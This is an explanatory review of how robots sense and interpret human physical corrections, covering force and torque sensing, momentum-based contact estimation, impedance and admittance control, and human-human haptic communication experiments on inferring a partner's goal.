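# What force and touch reveal about human intent when people physically correct robots

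## What does a robot measure when a person pushes it?

Physical human-robot interaction is contact in which a person and a robot exert forces on each other, directly or through an object. *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Farajtabar and Charbonneau, 2024) lists handshakes, dancing, rehabilitation, surgery and carrying loads together as examples. Engineers long treated such contact mainly as a hazard to limit or a disturbance to reject. Some newer research treats it as information, on the grounds that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong. How much a robot can learn from contact depends first on what it can measure.

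The example used throughout is a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table. A person sitting nearby puts a hand on the gripper and pushes it down. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar scene, in which an arm brings a mug down from a cabinet and carries it higher above the table than the person wants.

The push may be a physical correction, which is a deliberate push, pull or hold that a person uses to change what a robot is doing because they think it is wrong. For example, the robot may be carrying the cup too high, and the person wants it lower for the rest of the trip. The push may instead be momentary guidance, as when the cup has to dip under a hanging lamp and can then return to its old height. The person may also be using the arm as a handrail while getting up from a chair, or may have bumped into it while reaching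 for the sugar.

*Human-robot co-manipulation of extended objects* (2020) found that pairs of people carrying a large object together almost always exerted some force on each other front to back, even when the task was to move sideways or turn. The study doesn't establish why, but one of its hypotheses is that these forces steady the object and the people. If so, some of the force one partner feels from the other is not meant to communicate anything about the task.

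### Movement, goal and preference

A deliberate push can express an intention at any of three levels. Movement intent is about where to move now. *Intent-Aware Whole-Body Coordination for Human–Humanoid Collaborative Transport* (Song, Qin and colleagues, 2026), in which a humanoid robot and a person carry loads together, defines it as a set of desired velocities: forwards, sideways, turning, and the rate at which the load tilts. A goal is the result the person wants, such as the cup on the saucer by the window. A preference is about which features of the robot's behaviour matter to the person, and how much. Roboticists usually write preferences as a reward function, a formula that scores robot behaviour, typically by a weighted sum of features such as the cup's height and angle.

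A person who pushes the cup down 5 cm may want it lower at this instant, want it set down here, or want everything carried low. The last of these, a preference, is the most valuable to recover because it also applies where nobody has pushed. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a person pushes the arm closer to one table, and it then passes closer to a second table as well. A misread preference generalises just as readily. If the person pushed because of the lamp, the robot will now carry cups low all over the house.

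### Three ways to sense a hand

Robots sense loads, and no sensor measures any of these levels. *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the common instruments measure loads.

A wrist force-torque sensor contains an elastic structure that bends and twists slightly under load. Strain gauges convert this deformation into electrical signals, and a calibration converts the signals into six numbers that give the force along three axes and the torque, or turning force, about the same three. The combined force and torque at a point is called a wrench. Because the sensor sits between the arm and the gripper, it detects a hand pushing on the gripper or the cup, but not one pushing on the robot's elbow.

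A joint torque sensor sits inside a joint, usually between the gearbox and the next link, and twists slightly as the joint transmits load. It gives one torque reading per joint. A push on the elbow loads the joints between the elbow and the base, so an arm with a torque sensor in every joint can detect contact along most of its length.

Tactile skin covers the robot's surface with small sensing elements and is the most direct way to measure where the hand is. According to *UniTac* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025), rigid skins restrict movement, soft skins tear and give false readings where the robot touches itself at the joints, and both need wiring, power and calibration. *UniTac* instead uses a neural network to infer the contact point from joint positions and torques alone. On a Franka arm, it located touches to within 8.0 cm on average, roughly the width of a palm. That is accurate enough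 to distinguish the forearm from the gripper but, for most grippers, not the gripper from the cup. The arm also stood still during the touches and always had the same tool fitted.

Better joint sensors can measure touch in more detail. *Intrinsic Sense of Touch for Intuitive Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Iskandar, Albu-Schäffer and Dietrich, 2024) describes a research arm with more high-resolution force-torque sensors in its joints than the minimum needed. The system could follow a finger across the arm's bare surface accurately enough to recognise letters and digits that a person drew there. The remaining difficulty is interpreting a push on a cup, which, unlike a drawn letter, has no meaning agreed beforehand.

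### From joint torques to the person's force

Joint torque sensors measure every load on the joints, including the arm's weight and inertia, the cup, and any contact the task requires. To isolate the hand's force, the robot's software has to subtract the rest. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) is the main reference for the standard method, which uses the arm's momentum.

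The starting point is the arm's equation of motion:

M a + C v + g = τ + τₑ

Here v and a are the joint velocities and accelerations, M is the arm's inertia, C v is the forces that arise because the links swing around one another, g is gravity, τ is the torque that drives the joints, and τₑ is the unknown external torque. Solving directly for τₑ requires the acceleration, but most arms measure only joint position, and differentiating a position signal twice amplifies its noise until the answer is useless.

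Momentum, p = M v, avoids the problem because it needs only velocity. It changes at the rate

dp/dt = τ + Cᵀv − g + τₑ

Everything on the right except τₑ comes from a sensor or from the robot's model of itself. So the software predicts what the momentum should be if nobody were touching the arm, compares the prediction with the actual momentum, and multiplies the gap by a gain L. The result is the residual, r:

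r = L [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫ (τ + Cᵀv − g + r) dt ]

The r inside the integral stops the gap from growing for ever. Once r equals the external torque, prediction and measurement agree and r stops changing. Differentiating gives dr/dt = L(τₑ − r), so the residual r is a slightly delayed, smoothed copy of the external torque.

If a person pushes down with 10 N at a horizontal distance of 0.6 m from a joint, the external torque on that joint is 6 N·m. With a gain of 150 per second, which Haddadin and colleagues used in one simulation, the residual seems to a person to respond instantly, reaching about 3.8 N·m within 7 milliseconds and 5.7 N·m within 20.

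If the robot's task also involves contact, such as sliding the cup along the tabletop, the residual includes the torque from that contact too. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021) run the task a few times with nobody touching the arm and fit a statistical model to the resulting forces. During normal operation, they subtract the expected task torque from the residual to estimate the person's torque. The model predicts force as a function of time, so if the task runs late, the estimate would presumably still include some torque from the task's own contact.

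The last step converts joint torques into a wrench at the hand. A matrix called the Jacobian, J, relates joint velocities to the velocity of a chosen point on the arm, and its transpose turns a wrench at that point into joint torques. Running the relation backwards recovers the wrench, or as much of it as the joints carry:

h = (Jᵀ)⁺ (r − expected task torque)

The superscript + marks a pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to division that such a matrix allows.

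### What the residual leaves out

The subtraction is only as accurate as the model. Haddadin and colleagues list sensor noise, errors in the inertia and gravity terms, and friction that varies with load, temperature and time, all of which make the residual non-zero even when nobody is touching the robot. Engineers usually record the largest residual during a long stretch of untouched motion, add a margin, and ignore anything below that threshold. This limits false alarms, but the robot misses light touches and detects soft ones late. Placing torque sensors after the gearbox helps a good deal because the calculation then no longer includes motor friction.

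Filtering out the slow part of the signal helps a robot detect collisions, because collisions are abrupt and model errors tend to vary slowly. But a steady, deliberate push is also slow, so the filter removes it along with the errors.

Gravity is the simplest example. If the cup holds half a kilogram more than the model assumes, the residual shows about 5 N of downward force, just as it would if a hand pressed down with 5 N. Careful calibration reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. In *Compliance for Free*, Guda, Colomé and Torras (2026) calibrated their arm by holding it still in 15 poses to work out the weight of its tool. In *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support*, Tuma, Monetti and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a KUKA arm assists the motions of a person guiding it by hand. The vertical force estimate, which is the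 one needed to detect the push on the cup, was so sensitive to gravity errors that they removed it from the command that provides most of the assistance. They kept only horizontal forces and rotation about the vertical axis, where the estimate was good enough for 16 participants to guide the arm with significantly less effort.

A person's push is even harder to measure on a legged robot, because the ground pushes on the robot too. In *Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2026), the residual combines ground support forces, contact at the hand and model error, and a faster observer is more sensitive to noise and to flaws in the model.

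Converting torque to wrench also requires the contact point, and joint torques often aren't enough to locate it. In the example above, 10 N at 0.6 m loads the joint with 6 N·m, but so does 20 N at 0.3 m. Grinberg and Ding (2025), in *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor*, show that a flat two-joint leg has three unknowns (two force components and the contact's position along the link) but only two torque readings. The pattern of readings does show which link the contact is on, because a push loads only the joints between it and the base. To find the position on the link, Grinberg and Ding added a force-torque sensor at the base, and located contacts on a two-joint test arm to within a centimetre. Lippi and colleagues used a camera to locate the contact instead.

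If there are enough joints between the contact and the base, the robot can locate the contact without the extra sensor. Haddadin and colleagues show that when the hand exerts a pure force with no twist, the joint torques determine the line along which the force acts. That line generally crosses the link's surface at two points, and if the person is pushing rather than pulling, the contact is at the point where the force is directed into the link.

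Some forces don't show up in the joints' torque readings. If a robot's arm is stretched out straight and a person presses on its tip towards the shoulder, the force passes through the joint axes, so the structure carries it and no joint has to resist turning. Some components of a push near the base are missed for the same reason. Force estimates become less accurate as the arm approaches such a pose, so Tuma and colleagues fade theirs out nearby. Joint readings alone also can't separate several contacts at once, so a hand on the cup and an elbow leaning on the robot's forearm produce a single set of torques.

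### How the arm gives way

A robot also has to do something while the person pushes, and what it does shapes the measurement. Two schemes dominate.

Under impedance control the robot behaves like a spring and damper around its planned path. It gives way when someone pushes it, resists more the further it goes, and returns when they let go. In symbols, with all quantities now referring to the hand of the robot:

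F = m(a − a₀) + b(v − v₀) + K(x − x₀)

F is the person's push, and x₀, v₀ and a₀ are the planned position, velocity and acceleration. The designer chooses the apparent mass m, the damping b and the stiffness K, the force per unit of displacement in newtons per metre. Once the motion has settled, only the spring term remains, so a steady 10 N push against a stiffness of 200 N/m moves the cup 5 cm.

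Admittance control works in the opposite direction. It measures the force first and turns it into motion, so that the robot goes where the person pushes it. The version that Lippi and colleagues use when someone deliberately takes hold of the end of the arm has no spring:

m a + b v = F

A steady push now produces a steady speed equal to the force divided by the damping, F/b. With a damping of 100 N·s/m, 10 N of force lowers the cup at 10 cm per second while the push lasts, and the cup stays where the person leaves it. Other admittance controllers add a spring term, which pulls the cup back after the push ends.

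Shan and colleagues describe the trade-off between impedance and admittance control. Impedance control can make the whole arm yield without an extra force sensor, but friction and unexpected payloads pull the arm off its path. (The earlier half-kilogram error would make the 200 N/m arm sag by 2.5 cm, half as far as the push moves it.) Admittance control holds position more precisely, but it needs a good force measurement, and the arm yields only where the robot can measure force.

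Neither equation contains a term for what the person wants. Losey and colleagues criticize impedance control in particular for this, because the robot treats the push as a disturbance and resumes its planned path once the person lets go. That is the right response for the lamp, but a person who wants the cup carried lower has to keep pushing, or push again and again.

### Ten newtons, many targets

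The impedance-controlled arm has settled 5 cm below its planned path under a steady 10 N. The person must want the cup lower still, because they would have no reason to keep pushing if it were already where they wanted it. To find the target, the robot would have to work out how much lower.

A simple model treats the person as a spring too:

f = k(x∗ − x)

Here x is where the hand is, x∗ is where the person wants it to be, and k is the stiffness of the person's arm. If k is 100 N/m, a force of 10 N means the hand is 10 cm short of x∗, so x∗ lies 15 cm from the planned path. If k is 500 N/m, the hand is only 2 cm short, and x∗ lies 7 cm from the path. In general the distance is F/K + F/k, where F/K is known and F/k can take any positive value.

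Measuring the cup's position adds no information about the person, because the 5 cm follows from the 10 N and the robot's own stiffness. Guda and colleagues prove the general case for recordings of people operating robots. Multiplying the person's stiffness by any number and dividing the remaining distance to the target by the same number leaves the force unchanged. Every stiffness therefore fits the data for some choice of target, and more data of the same kind will not show which one is right.

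Their solution is to measure the target separately. The operator moves one arm, the leader, while a second arm, the follower, wipes a whiteboard. The gap between the two arms shows how far the operator's spring is stretched, so the stiffness can be calculated. Of five trained controllers, only the one trained on these stiffness values pressed harder when told to wipe firmly (9.1 N against 6.4 N). When a person's hand is directly on the gripper, as in the cup example, there is no second arm to measure, so the extra information has to come from somewhere else.

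One candidate is movement over time. Suppose the robot halves its own stiffness, from 200 to 100 N/m, while the person keeps the same target and the same arm stiffness. The cup sinks further, and the force drops by an amount that depends on the person's arm:

| Stiffness of the person's arm | Desired point, measured from the planned path | Force after the robot halves its stiffness |
|---|---|---|
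| 100 N/m | 15 cm | 7.5 N |
| 200 N/m | 10 cm | 6.7 N |
| 500 N/m | 7 cm | 5.8 N |

All three people pushed with 10 N at first, but the robot can tell them apart by the second reading. In the simulations of *Improving Tracking through Human-Robot Sensory Augmentation* (2020), the robot likewise estimates how strongly its partner reacts to error and uses this to estimate the partner's desired trajectory. The trajectory estimate is somewhat inaccurate where the direction of movement keeps changing.

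The test assumes that the person's target and stiffness stay constant, which is doubtful for a real arm because people tense up and relax. In the model in *Interacting humans and robots can improve sensory prediction by adapting their viscoelasticity* (2024), each partner continually adjusts their own stiffness and damping in response to what they feel of the other. If k drifts while the robot runs its test, the drift produces a false target estimate. The differences in the last column are also small, between 0.8 and 1.7 N, so an error in the assumed weight of the coffee could easily obscure them unless it stayed the same for both readings.

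A second option is to measure the stiffness of the person's arm directly. *Human-Like Robot Impedance Regulation Skill Learning from Human-Human Demonstrations* (2025) estimates the stiffness of a demonstrator's arm along its path, then uses the spring equation to calculate the trajectory the demonstrator was aiming for. This method suits laboratory demonstrations better than everyday settings such as kitchens.

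Context is the third, and probably the most practical. The system in *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control* (2026) holds a list of possible targets and compares the direction of the person's force with the direction from the robot's hand to each target. It treats a target as more probable the more closely the two directions match. This method doesn't need a stiffness value, but the true target has to be on the list and the candidates have to lie in different directions. If a tray is 7 cm below the planned path and the tabletop is 15 cm below it, the person pushes in the same direction for both, so the system can't tell which one they mean.

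A robot can learn to combine these clues without explicitly solving any equation. Song and colleagues model a person's force as proportional to the difference between the person's desired and current velocity, so the force fades as the robot complies. This creates a related ambiguity, because a reading of zero could come from someone content to walk briskly or someone content to stand still. Their controller uses a history of the robot's joint readings instead of a single force, and it substantially reduced the force people needed to guide a load during a sustained carry. However, it learned what those histories mean from a simulated person whose pushes followed a rule the researchers wrote.

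All of this assumes that the person is pushing toward a target. The spring equation also gives an x∗ when someone bumps the arm while reaching for the sugar or leans on it to stand up, and that value looks no different from one produced by a real correction. Classifiers that separate deliberate from accidental contact can screen out some of these cases. Even for a deliberate push, x∗ is only a position. Correctly placing it 15 cm below the robot's path doesn't establish whether the person wants the cup put down there or carried at that height from now on. Methods that learn preferences from pushes have to resolve that ambiguity.

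## What do two people with the same goal learn through a physical link?

Two people carrying a table through a doorway face much the same problem as the robot. Each feels the other's pull but not what the other is aiming at, yet they usually get the table through. Researchers use the term haptic communication for the information that partners exchange through touch, force and the felt movement of their own limbs. They often study it in dyads, pairs of people who do a task together while physically linked. In their most common task, both people know they share a goal, which ought to be the easiest case for reading intent from force.

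### Pairs who did not know they were linked

In *Two is better than one*, Ganesh, Takagi and colleagues (2014) seated two people opposite each other with the lights off, each holding the handle of a robotic device under a table. Each person's screen showed the same moving target and a cursor for their own hand, but not their partner's cursor. Each tried to keep their cursor on the target for a minute at a time. In half of the 60 trials, the devices simulated an elastic band that pulled the two hands together whenever their positions differed. For 40 trials, the experimenters rotated the cursor's movement by 80 degrees relative to the hand so that everyone had something to learn.

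The experimenters told participants only that outside forces would sometimes help and sometimes disturb them in some trials. Of 54 people questioned afterwards, two had realised what the forces were.

Both members of a pair tracked the target better while linked. The worse tracker's improvement is unsurprising, since the band pulled their hand towards a more accurate one, but the better tracker also improved despite a constant pull towards a less accurate hand. The participants believed they had done worse in the linked trials.

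Ganesh and colleagues concluded that the mutual benefit depends on a partner who reacts. To test whether any force would help by making people tense their arms or pay attention, they replayed forces recorded from an earlier pair who had followed the same target. The replayed forces made people worse at tracking. In another version, the band joined each person to the recorded hand movements of someone who had tracked the target alone. This helped people who were worse than the recorded tracker, though less than a live partner did, and it hindered people who were better.

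Beckers, van Asseldonk and van der Kooij (2020), in *Haptic human–human interaction does not improve individual visuomotor adaptation*, repeated the experiment with 80 people. They confirmed that a link improves tracking while it lasts, even with a slightly worse partner. But the link hindered people once their partner's error was more than about 30% larger than their own. They could not reproduce a 2014 claim that practising with a partner makes people better at the task when they later do it alone.

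### Four explanations of the benefit

In *Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner's goal to enhance their movements*, Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues (2017) compared four explanations of what the better tracker could be getting from the band. In their experiment, 18 people each did ten one-minute trials, five of them with a band connecting the partners' hands. The band's stiffness was 120 N/m, so a 5 cm separation produced a pull of 6 N. They measured improvement as 1 − e_c/e, where e is a person's tracking error alone and e_c is the error while connected. They then simulated pairs of people who differed only in how they used the force.

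| What each person aims at | Predicted effect on the better partner | Predicted effect on the worse partner |
|---|---|---|
| The target, ignoring the partner ("no computation") | No improvement | Improves |
| The partner's hand when it is nearer the target, otherwise the target ("follow the better") | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| A weighted average of the target and the partner's hand ("multi-sensory integration") | Gets worse | Gets worse |
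| A weighted average of the target as seen and the partner's inferred target ("interpersonal goal integration") | Improves | Improves |

The real pairs' results matched only the last row. In the "no computation" simulation, the band pulls the worse partner closer to the target but does not help the better one.

Following the better partner's hand probably fails because even a good tracker's hand lags behind the target and wobbles, so anyone who steers towards it copies those errors along with the skill. Averaging the hand's position with the target's reduces the errors but doesn't remove them. It would help to have the partner's estimate of where the target is going, without the errors their arm makes in following it.

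Takagi and colleagues stress that a person can tell from the band's force where the partner's hand is, but must infer from the hand's motion where the partner wants it to go.

### How the model gets from a hand to a target

Suppose that Ana and Ben are the two partners, and Ana is trying to work out Ben's target. She feels the force in the band:

F = K(h′ − h) + D(v′ − v)

Here h and v are the position and velocity of Ana's hand, h′ and v′ are those of Ben's, and K and D are the band's stiffness and damping. Ana can feel both her own hand and the force, so she can work out where Ben's hand is. By following it over time she can also estimate how hard he is driving it. The model assumes that he drives it in proportion to its distance from his target t′:

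u′ = L(t′ − h′)

The full version has similar terms for velocity and acceleration. L measures how strongly Ben corrects his errors, and it causes the same problem as the unknown arm stiffness in the spring example.

The model gets around this by first assuming that Ben is chasing the target on Ana's screen. If his hand is 4 cm short of that target and he drives it forward with 8 N, L must be 200 N/m. A moment later his hand is again 4 cm short, but he drives it with 10 N. With L held at 200 N/m, his target must be 5 cm ahead of his hand, so Ben expects the target to be 1 cm farther ahead than Ana does. In practice, the model makes both estimates continuously and lets L drift.

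Ana then combines Ben's target with her own, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable, so even a worse partner can help her. If her estimates are typically off by 1 cm and his by 2 cm, and their errors are independent, the best combination gives hers four times the weight of his and is typically off by about 0.9 cm. Ben gains far more from the exchange than Ana does.

Takagi and colleagues also built the model into a robot partner and linked it to 12 people. The robot's tracking error was 2 cm lower than the human average in one session, equal to it in another, and 3.5 cm higher in the third. The participants improved in all three sessions, about as much as people linked to human partners of similar relative skill. Imperial College London, where some of the researchers work, reports that people in a later experiment could not tell the robot partner from a human one.

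### Stiffer links carry more and cost more

Two people carrying a table feel each other's movements more clearly than two people carrying a mattress. Takagi, Usai and colleagues (2018), in *Haptic communication between humans is tuned by the hard or soft mechanics*, measured how much the stiffness of the link matters. They connected 14 pairs of people at the wrist through virtual springs of 17.2, 1.7 and 0.3 N·m per radian. When one partner's wrist is a degree ahead of the other's, the stiffest spring produces a torque of 0.3 N·m and the softest about 0.005 N·m, which would be easy to miss. Each person saw the target as a cloud of ten dots, and electrodes on the forearm recorded muscle activity.

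The worse partner improved most with the hard spring. The better partner tracked equally well with all three springs, but with the medium and hard ones worked harder than when alone. These results did not match a simulation in which the better partner led and the worse one followed, although they seem to suggest that arrangement and Takagi and colleagues had expected it for stiff links. In the simulation, both partners got worse, and it greatly overestimated their effort.

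The 2017 model didn't fit either. It predicted the same improvement at every stiffness because it assumed that people estimate their partner's target equally well through any link. To test this assumption, the researchers asked another eight people to follow a target that they could feel through each of the three springs but couldn't see. Their errors were larger with softer springs. Once the model included this extra noise, it reproduced the main trends in both tracking and effort, though not every detail. The size of the noise came from this separate experiment, not from tuning the simulation to match, which counts in the model's favour.

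Studies disagree somewhat about how stiff the link should be. Ganesh and colleagues found that people with a better partner gained most at 120 N/m and less at 60 or 180 N/m, but only two pairs used the softest band and three the stiffest. Beckers and colleagues, with ten pairs at each of two stiffnesses, found that people with a better partner gained more at 250 N/m than at 120 N/m.

People also adjust the link themselves by tensing opposing muscles to stiffen the wrist. *Interacting humans and robots can improve sensory prediction by adapting their viscoelasticity* analyses data from 22 pairs in which each person saw either a sharp target or a blurred one. People relaxed their wrists when their own view was blurred, and stiffened them somewhat when their partner's was. This makes sense if they are trying to let in good information and keep out bad. It also suggests that the stiffness of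 someone's arm depends partly on how sure they are. If that holds for people correcting robots, a gentle push on a robot holding a cup could mean the cup is nearly where the person wants it, or that the person isn't sure where it should go.

The same study applied the principle to a robot. When the robot's view of the target was poor and its human partner's was clear, the robot cut its stiffness from about 41 to 9 N·m per radian. The 12 participants then spent less effort than with a robot that stayed stiff, because they no longer had to work against the robot's mistakes.

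### Which part of the force carries the information?

When two people move a load together, their forces both move the load and carry information. Colomer, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Interacting humans use forces in specific frequencies to exchange information by touch*, tried to separate these two roles. Two people pushed a rigid 16.5 kg slider, with a handle at each end, back and forth between two marks in time with a metronome. In the main experiment, with 14 pairs, only one person heard the beat and only the other saw the marks, so they shared the task but neither had enough information to do it alone.

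To measure who influenced whom, Colomer and colleagues used a prediction test called Granger causality. The analyst predicts one partner's force from that partner's own recent forces, then adds the other partner's recent forces and checks whether the prediction improves. If it does, the second person's forces "Granger-cause" the first person's. Repeating the test in the other direction shows whether one partner influences the other more, and a version of the method separates the influence by frequency. As a baseline, they ran the same analysis on forces from people who had never been partners, since even strangers doing the same rhythmic task push in somewhat similar ways.

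The slider moved back and forth less than once per second, and near that frequency neither partner clearly dominated. Between 2.15 and 7 Hz, the person who heard the beat influenced the person who saw the marks much more than the reverse, even though the person who saw the marks pushed harder. When partners swapped roles, the direction of influence swapped too. Pairs with more one-sided influence also stopped the slider closer to the marks. In a second experiment, six pairs in which both people heard the beat and saw the marks influenced each other less overall, with no consistent imbalance.

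A robot that smoothed its force readings down to the rhythm of the task would throw this band away. (The residual described earlier would keep it: with a gain of 150 per second, it follows changes up to roughly 24 Hz.)

The band's exact limits are less certain than its existence, because Colomer and colleagues set them after seeing where influence rose and fell in their own data, and the strongest frequency differed from pair to pair. Granger causality also can't distinguish communication from mechanical effects. On a rigid slider, one person's push jolts the other's arm, and the arm's resistance would count as influence. The role swap best addresses this concern, because the slider and the people stayed the same and only their information changed. Oddly, though, greater influence from the person with the beat was associated with better aim, not better timing.

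### Does a good fit mean that people infer goals?

The goal-inference model did better than the alternatives its designers chose, but this does not show that people do what the model does. Takagi and colleagues left open how the nervous system represents a partner.

Plain mechanics is the most serious alternative explanation. *Human-machine-human interaction in motor control and rehabilitation* (2021), a review, lists among the possible explanations that the link simply corrects erratic tracking. That might help both partners. If a rigid bar held two equally accurate hands at the average of where each would have gone, and their errors were independent, the typical error would fall by 29%. With unequal partners, the better one would still gain as long as the other's error was less than about 73% larger. Combining two equally reliable estimates of the target would reduce the error by the same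 29%. So the fact that both partners improve doesn't show, on its own, whether they are inferring each other's goals or merely holding the same bar.

The main evidence against the mechanical account is the "no computation" simulation, in which the better partner gained nothing. But that result depends on what sort of mistakes the simulated people make. A link can average out much of their error if their mistakes are scattered, but little if they all lag behind the target in the same way. The mechanical account also easily explains the limit that Beckers and colleagues found, since a poor enough partner will pull anyone off target. Goal inference has more trouble explaining it, because an extra estimate with the right weight should never do harm, however poor it is. A defender of goal inference can answer that the band still pulls on Ana's hand, whatever she infers from it.

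The replay experiments are also hard to reconcile with goal inference. The movements were recorded from someone tracking the same target, so they should have carried useful information, yet better trackers did worse when connected to them. Perhaps people can infer a goal only from a partner who gives way when pulled. But a replayed hand that never gives way also pulls harder on the person connected to it, so mechanics alone might explain the loss.

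Ganesh and colleagues also linked people directly to the target. No partner could give better information, and most of these participants noticed the help. Yet at comparable gaps in skill, they improved less than people linked to another novice, and a link to an expert also helped less than a link to a novice. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that people expect a partner to move as they do themselves, and benefit less from one who doesn't. That fits a model in which Ana interprets Ben's pull by imagining how she would track the target, but it means that her accuracy depends on how similarly Ben tracks it.

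Takagi and colleagues showed that a robot running this algorithm helps people about as much as a human partner does. They did not build robots based on the three rival models, so the experiment doesn't rule those models out.

The more modest claim that forces can act as signals has better evidence. *Low-force human–human hand interactions induce gait changes through sensorimotor engagement* (2024) found that hand forces far too small to push a walking partner along still changed how that partner walked. This result and the role swap on the slider make it unlikely that people respond to each other's forces only mechanically. It is much less certain that they infer a goal from those forces, as the model does.

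### A shared target is a long way from a preference

Even if the model is right, "goal" has a narrow meaning here. *Individuals physically interacting in a group rapidly coordinate their movement* (2019) defines a movement goal as the partner's desired state, which in the tracking task is a constantly changing position on the screen. Everyone had instructions to stay on the target, so nobody had a preference to convey. Ana already knows that Ben wants to stay on the target, but she may learn from the band where he thinks the target is.

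The model also works only if the two share a target. Suppose the robot plans to carry the coffee 30 cm above the table, the person wants it at 15 cm, and the person pushes down with 10 N while the cup is exactly on its planned path. If the robot started by assuming a shared target, as Ana does, it would put the person's distance from the target at zero. No value of L turns a distance of zero into 10 N, so the push would look like noise, even though it is the robot's clearest evidence that they disagree.

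Suppose instead that the robot learned the person's target some other way. If it treated that target as an equally reliable second opinion, it would still average the two heights and carry the cup at 22.5 cm. Averaging is right when both parties are estimating the same quantity, but the person with the coffee isn't estimating the robot's planned height. Takagi and colleagues made the related point in 2018 that when partners compete, estimating the other's goal is still useful, but a person would not blend it with their own.

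Pace is the closest thing to a personal preference in this research. In *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction* (2026), ten pairs moved their wrists between targets at their own pace, first alone and then joined by a virtual band. Some people were habitually faster than others, but linked partners quickly settled on a common speed. The torque between them averaged less than 0.1 N·m and showed no significant relationship to the difference between their individual speeds. Once partners had adapted to each other, the size of the force was therefore little guide to how much their habits differed, though a study of ten pairs could easily miss a weak relationship.

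## Can one person read another's intention by force when their goals or knowledge differ?

Someone who pushes a robot's cup down usually knows something the robot doesn't, such as that a lamp hangs in the way, or wants something different, such as the cup held lower. Experiments in which two partners track a shared target test neither situation. A smaller group of experiments comes closer. In these, either one partner is told something the other has to find out by touch, or the two partners have different goals.

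### Finding a direction that nobody moves in

In *Communication and Inference of Intended Movement Direction during Human–Human Physical Interaction*, Mojtahedi, Whitsell and colleagues (2017) had ten pairs of people hold a shared handle that could slide in a horizontal plane. Before each trial, an experimenter showed one person, the leader, a number for one of 12 directions, spaced like the hours on a clock. The leader had to plan a movement in that direction without making it, and keep the handle as near the centre as possible. The other person, the follower, could push and pull the handle anywhere within 5 cm of the centre. At the end of each 30-second trial, the follower wrote down the direction they thought the leader had planned. The two could not talk, and nobody told them whether the answers were right.

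Guessing would give the right answer 8.3% of the time. Early on, followers could not consistently get more than 60% right. After 24 practice trials, the five pairs who could see the handle's position as a dot on a screen averaged 87% and the five who couldn't averaged 83%, but the difference was not significant. Most wrong answers were off by only one direction, and counting those as correct raises the averages to 95% and 96%. Followers did better with the four main directions (93.5%) than with the slanted ones (80.5%).

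Followers seem to have read the leader's intention from how easily the leader's arm gave way. Mojtahedi and colleagues roughly estimated stiffness in each direction by dividing the change in force by the change in displacement. Stiffness was lowest in the direction the leader had in mind. During the first 24 trials, it wasn't reliably higher in the opposite direction, so at that stage the pairs were communicating a line more than a direction along it. With practice, stiffness in the intended direction came to differ significantly from stiffness in every other direction except the two next to it, and most of the followers' mistakes also involved those two.

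This measure depends on how the follower probed as well as on how the leader resisted, as Mojtahedi and colleagues acknowledge. It is also unclear whether leaders meant to signal anything. A leader's arm might loosen automatically when the leader plans a movement, or leaders might have learned to loosen it in the right direction. The researchers favour the second explanation because pairs improved with practice, but pairs would also have improved if followers had only got better at reading an unchanging cue.

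A robot holding a cup could use the follower's method by nudging the cup slightly in several directions and feeling which way the person's hand resists least. It would only have to compare directions, so it wouldn't need to know how stiff the person's arm is overall. It would learn which way to move the cup but not how far. Mojtahedi and colleagues also consider 30 seconds too long for working with robots. Their followers used nearly all the time they had, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly they could have answered, and choosing between fewer directions might be faster.

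### Leading a partner by the hands

Dancers have much less time. In *Small forces that differ with prior motor experience can communicate movement goals*, Sawers, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2017) asked 22 pairs to step forwards and backwards together while holding a force-sensing handle in each hand. Both partners wore blindfolds and earphones. The leader, who had learned the step patterns from a video, heard a metronome, while the follower heard white noise and had not been taught the steps. In the harder version, the leader performed two irregular sequences and a regular one in random order at 63 beats a minute, so the follower had about a second to work out whether to step forwards, step back or stay put.

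Six of the pairs were two expert dancers, eight were an expert leading a novice, and eight were two novices. All of them managed the task to some degree. In the harder version, peak forces averaged 15.8 N between experts, 10.0 N when an expert led a novice, and 6.5 N between novices. The handles were under compression when the leader moved forwards and under tension when the leader moved back. The average forces in these two phases differed by 27.5 N for pairs of experts but only 7 N for pairs of novices, which presumably made the phases harder for novices to tell apart.

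Experts who led novices produced a gap of only about 14 N, so an expert leader alone was not enough to make the signal clearer. Sawers and colleagues suggest that trained followers hold their arms firm, as partner dancers learn to do, so that a given movement of the leader's hand produces a larger force. If so, the convention works only when both partners have learned it. A robot that yields easily to every touch may be comfortable to push, but like a novice follower, it would turn the same hand movement into a smaller force.

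Over ten trials, pairs of experts reduced the average mismatch in their positions from 57 mm to 13 mm. The range of forces between them hardly changed, which suggests that they got better at interpreting the forces rather than producing them. Sawers and colleagues report no significant improvement in either of the other groups, but the contrast with novice pairs is less certain. The novices' mismatch fell from 60 mm to 39 mm, and the reported p-value of 0.53 for this change is inconsistent with the test statistic, which gives about 0.05.

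People can pick up a simple message sent through force even if they have never learned a convention for it. In *Low-force human–human hand interactions induce gait changes through sensorimotor engagement*, a partner-dancing teacher with more than 20 years' experience walked backwards while ten novices took turns walking forwards, linked to her by handles. Each novice wore a blindfold and heard white noise. The researchers told the novices that their partner might suggest a different way of walking and that they should try to cooperate. Only the teacher knew whether she was meant to slow the novice's steps, speed them up or leave them unchanged.

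Novices' step frequency was 29% lower when she meant to slow them and 18% higher when she meant to speed them up than in trials where she left their pace alone. In the eight pairs with force data, she slowed them with an average of about 3 N of compression and sped them up with about 2 N of tension. The power passing through the hands was 3 to 700 times smaller than walking requires.

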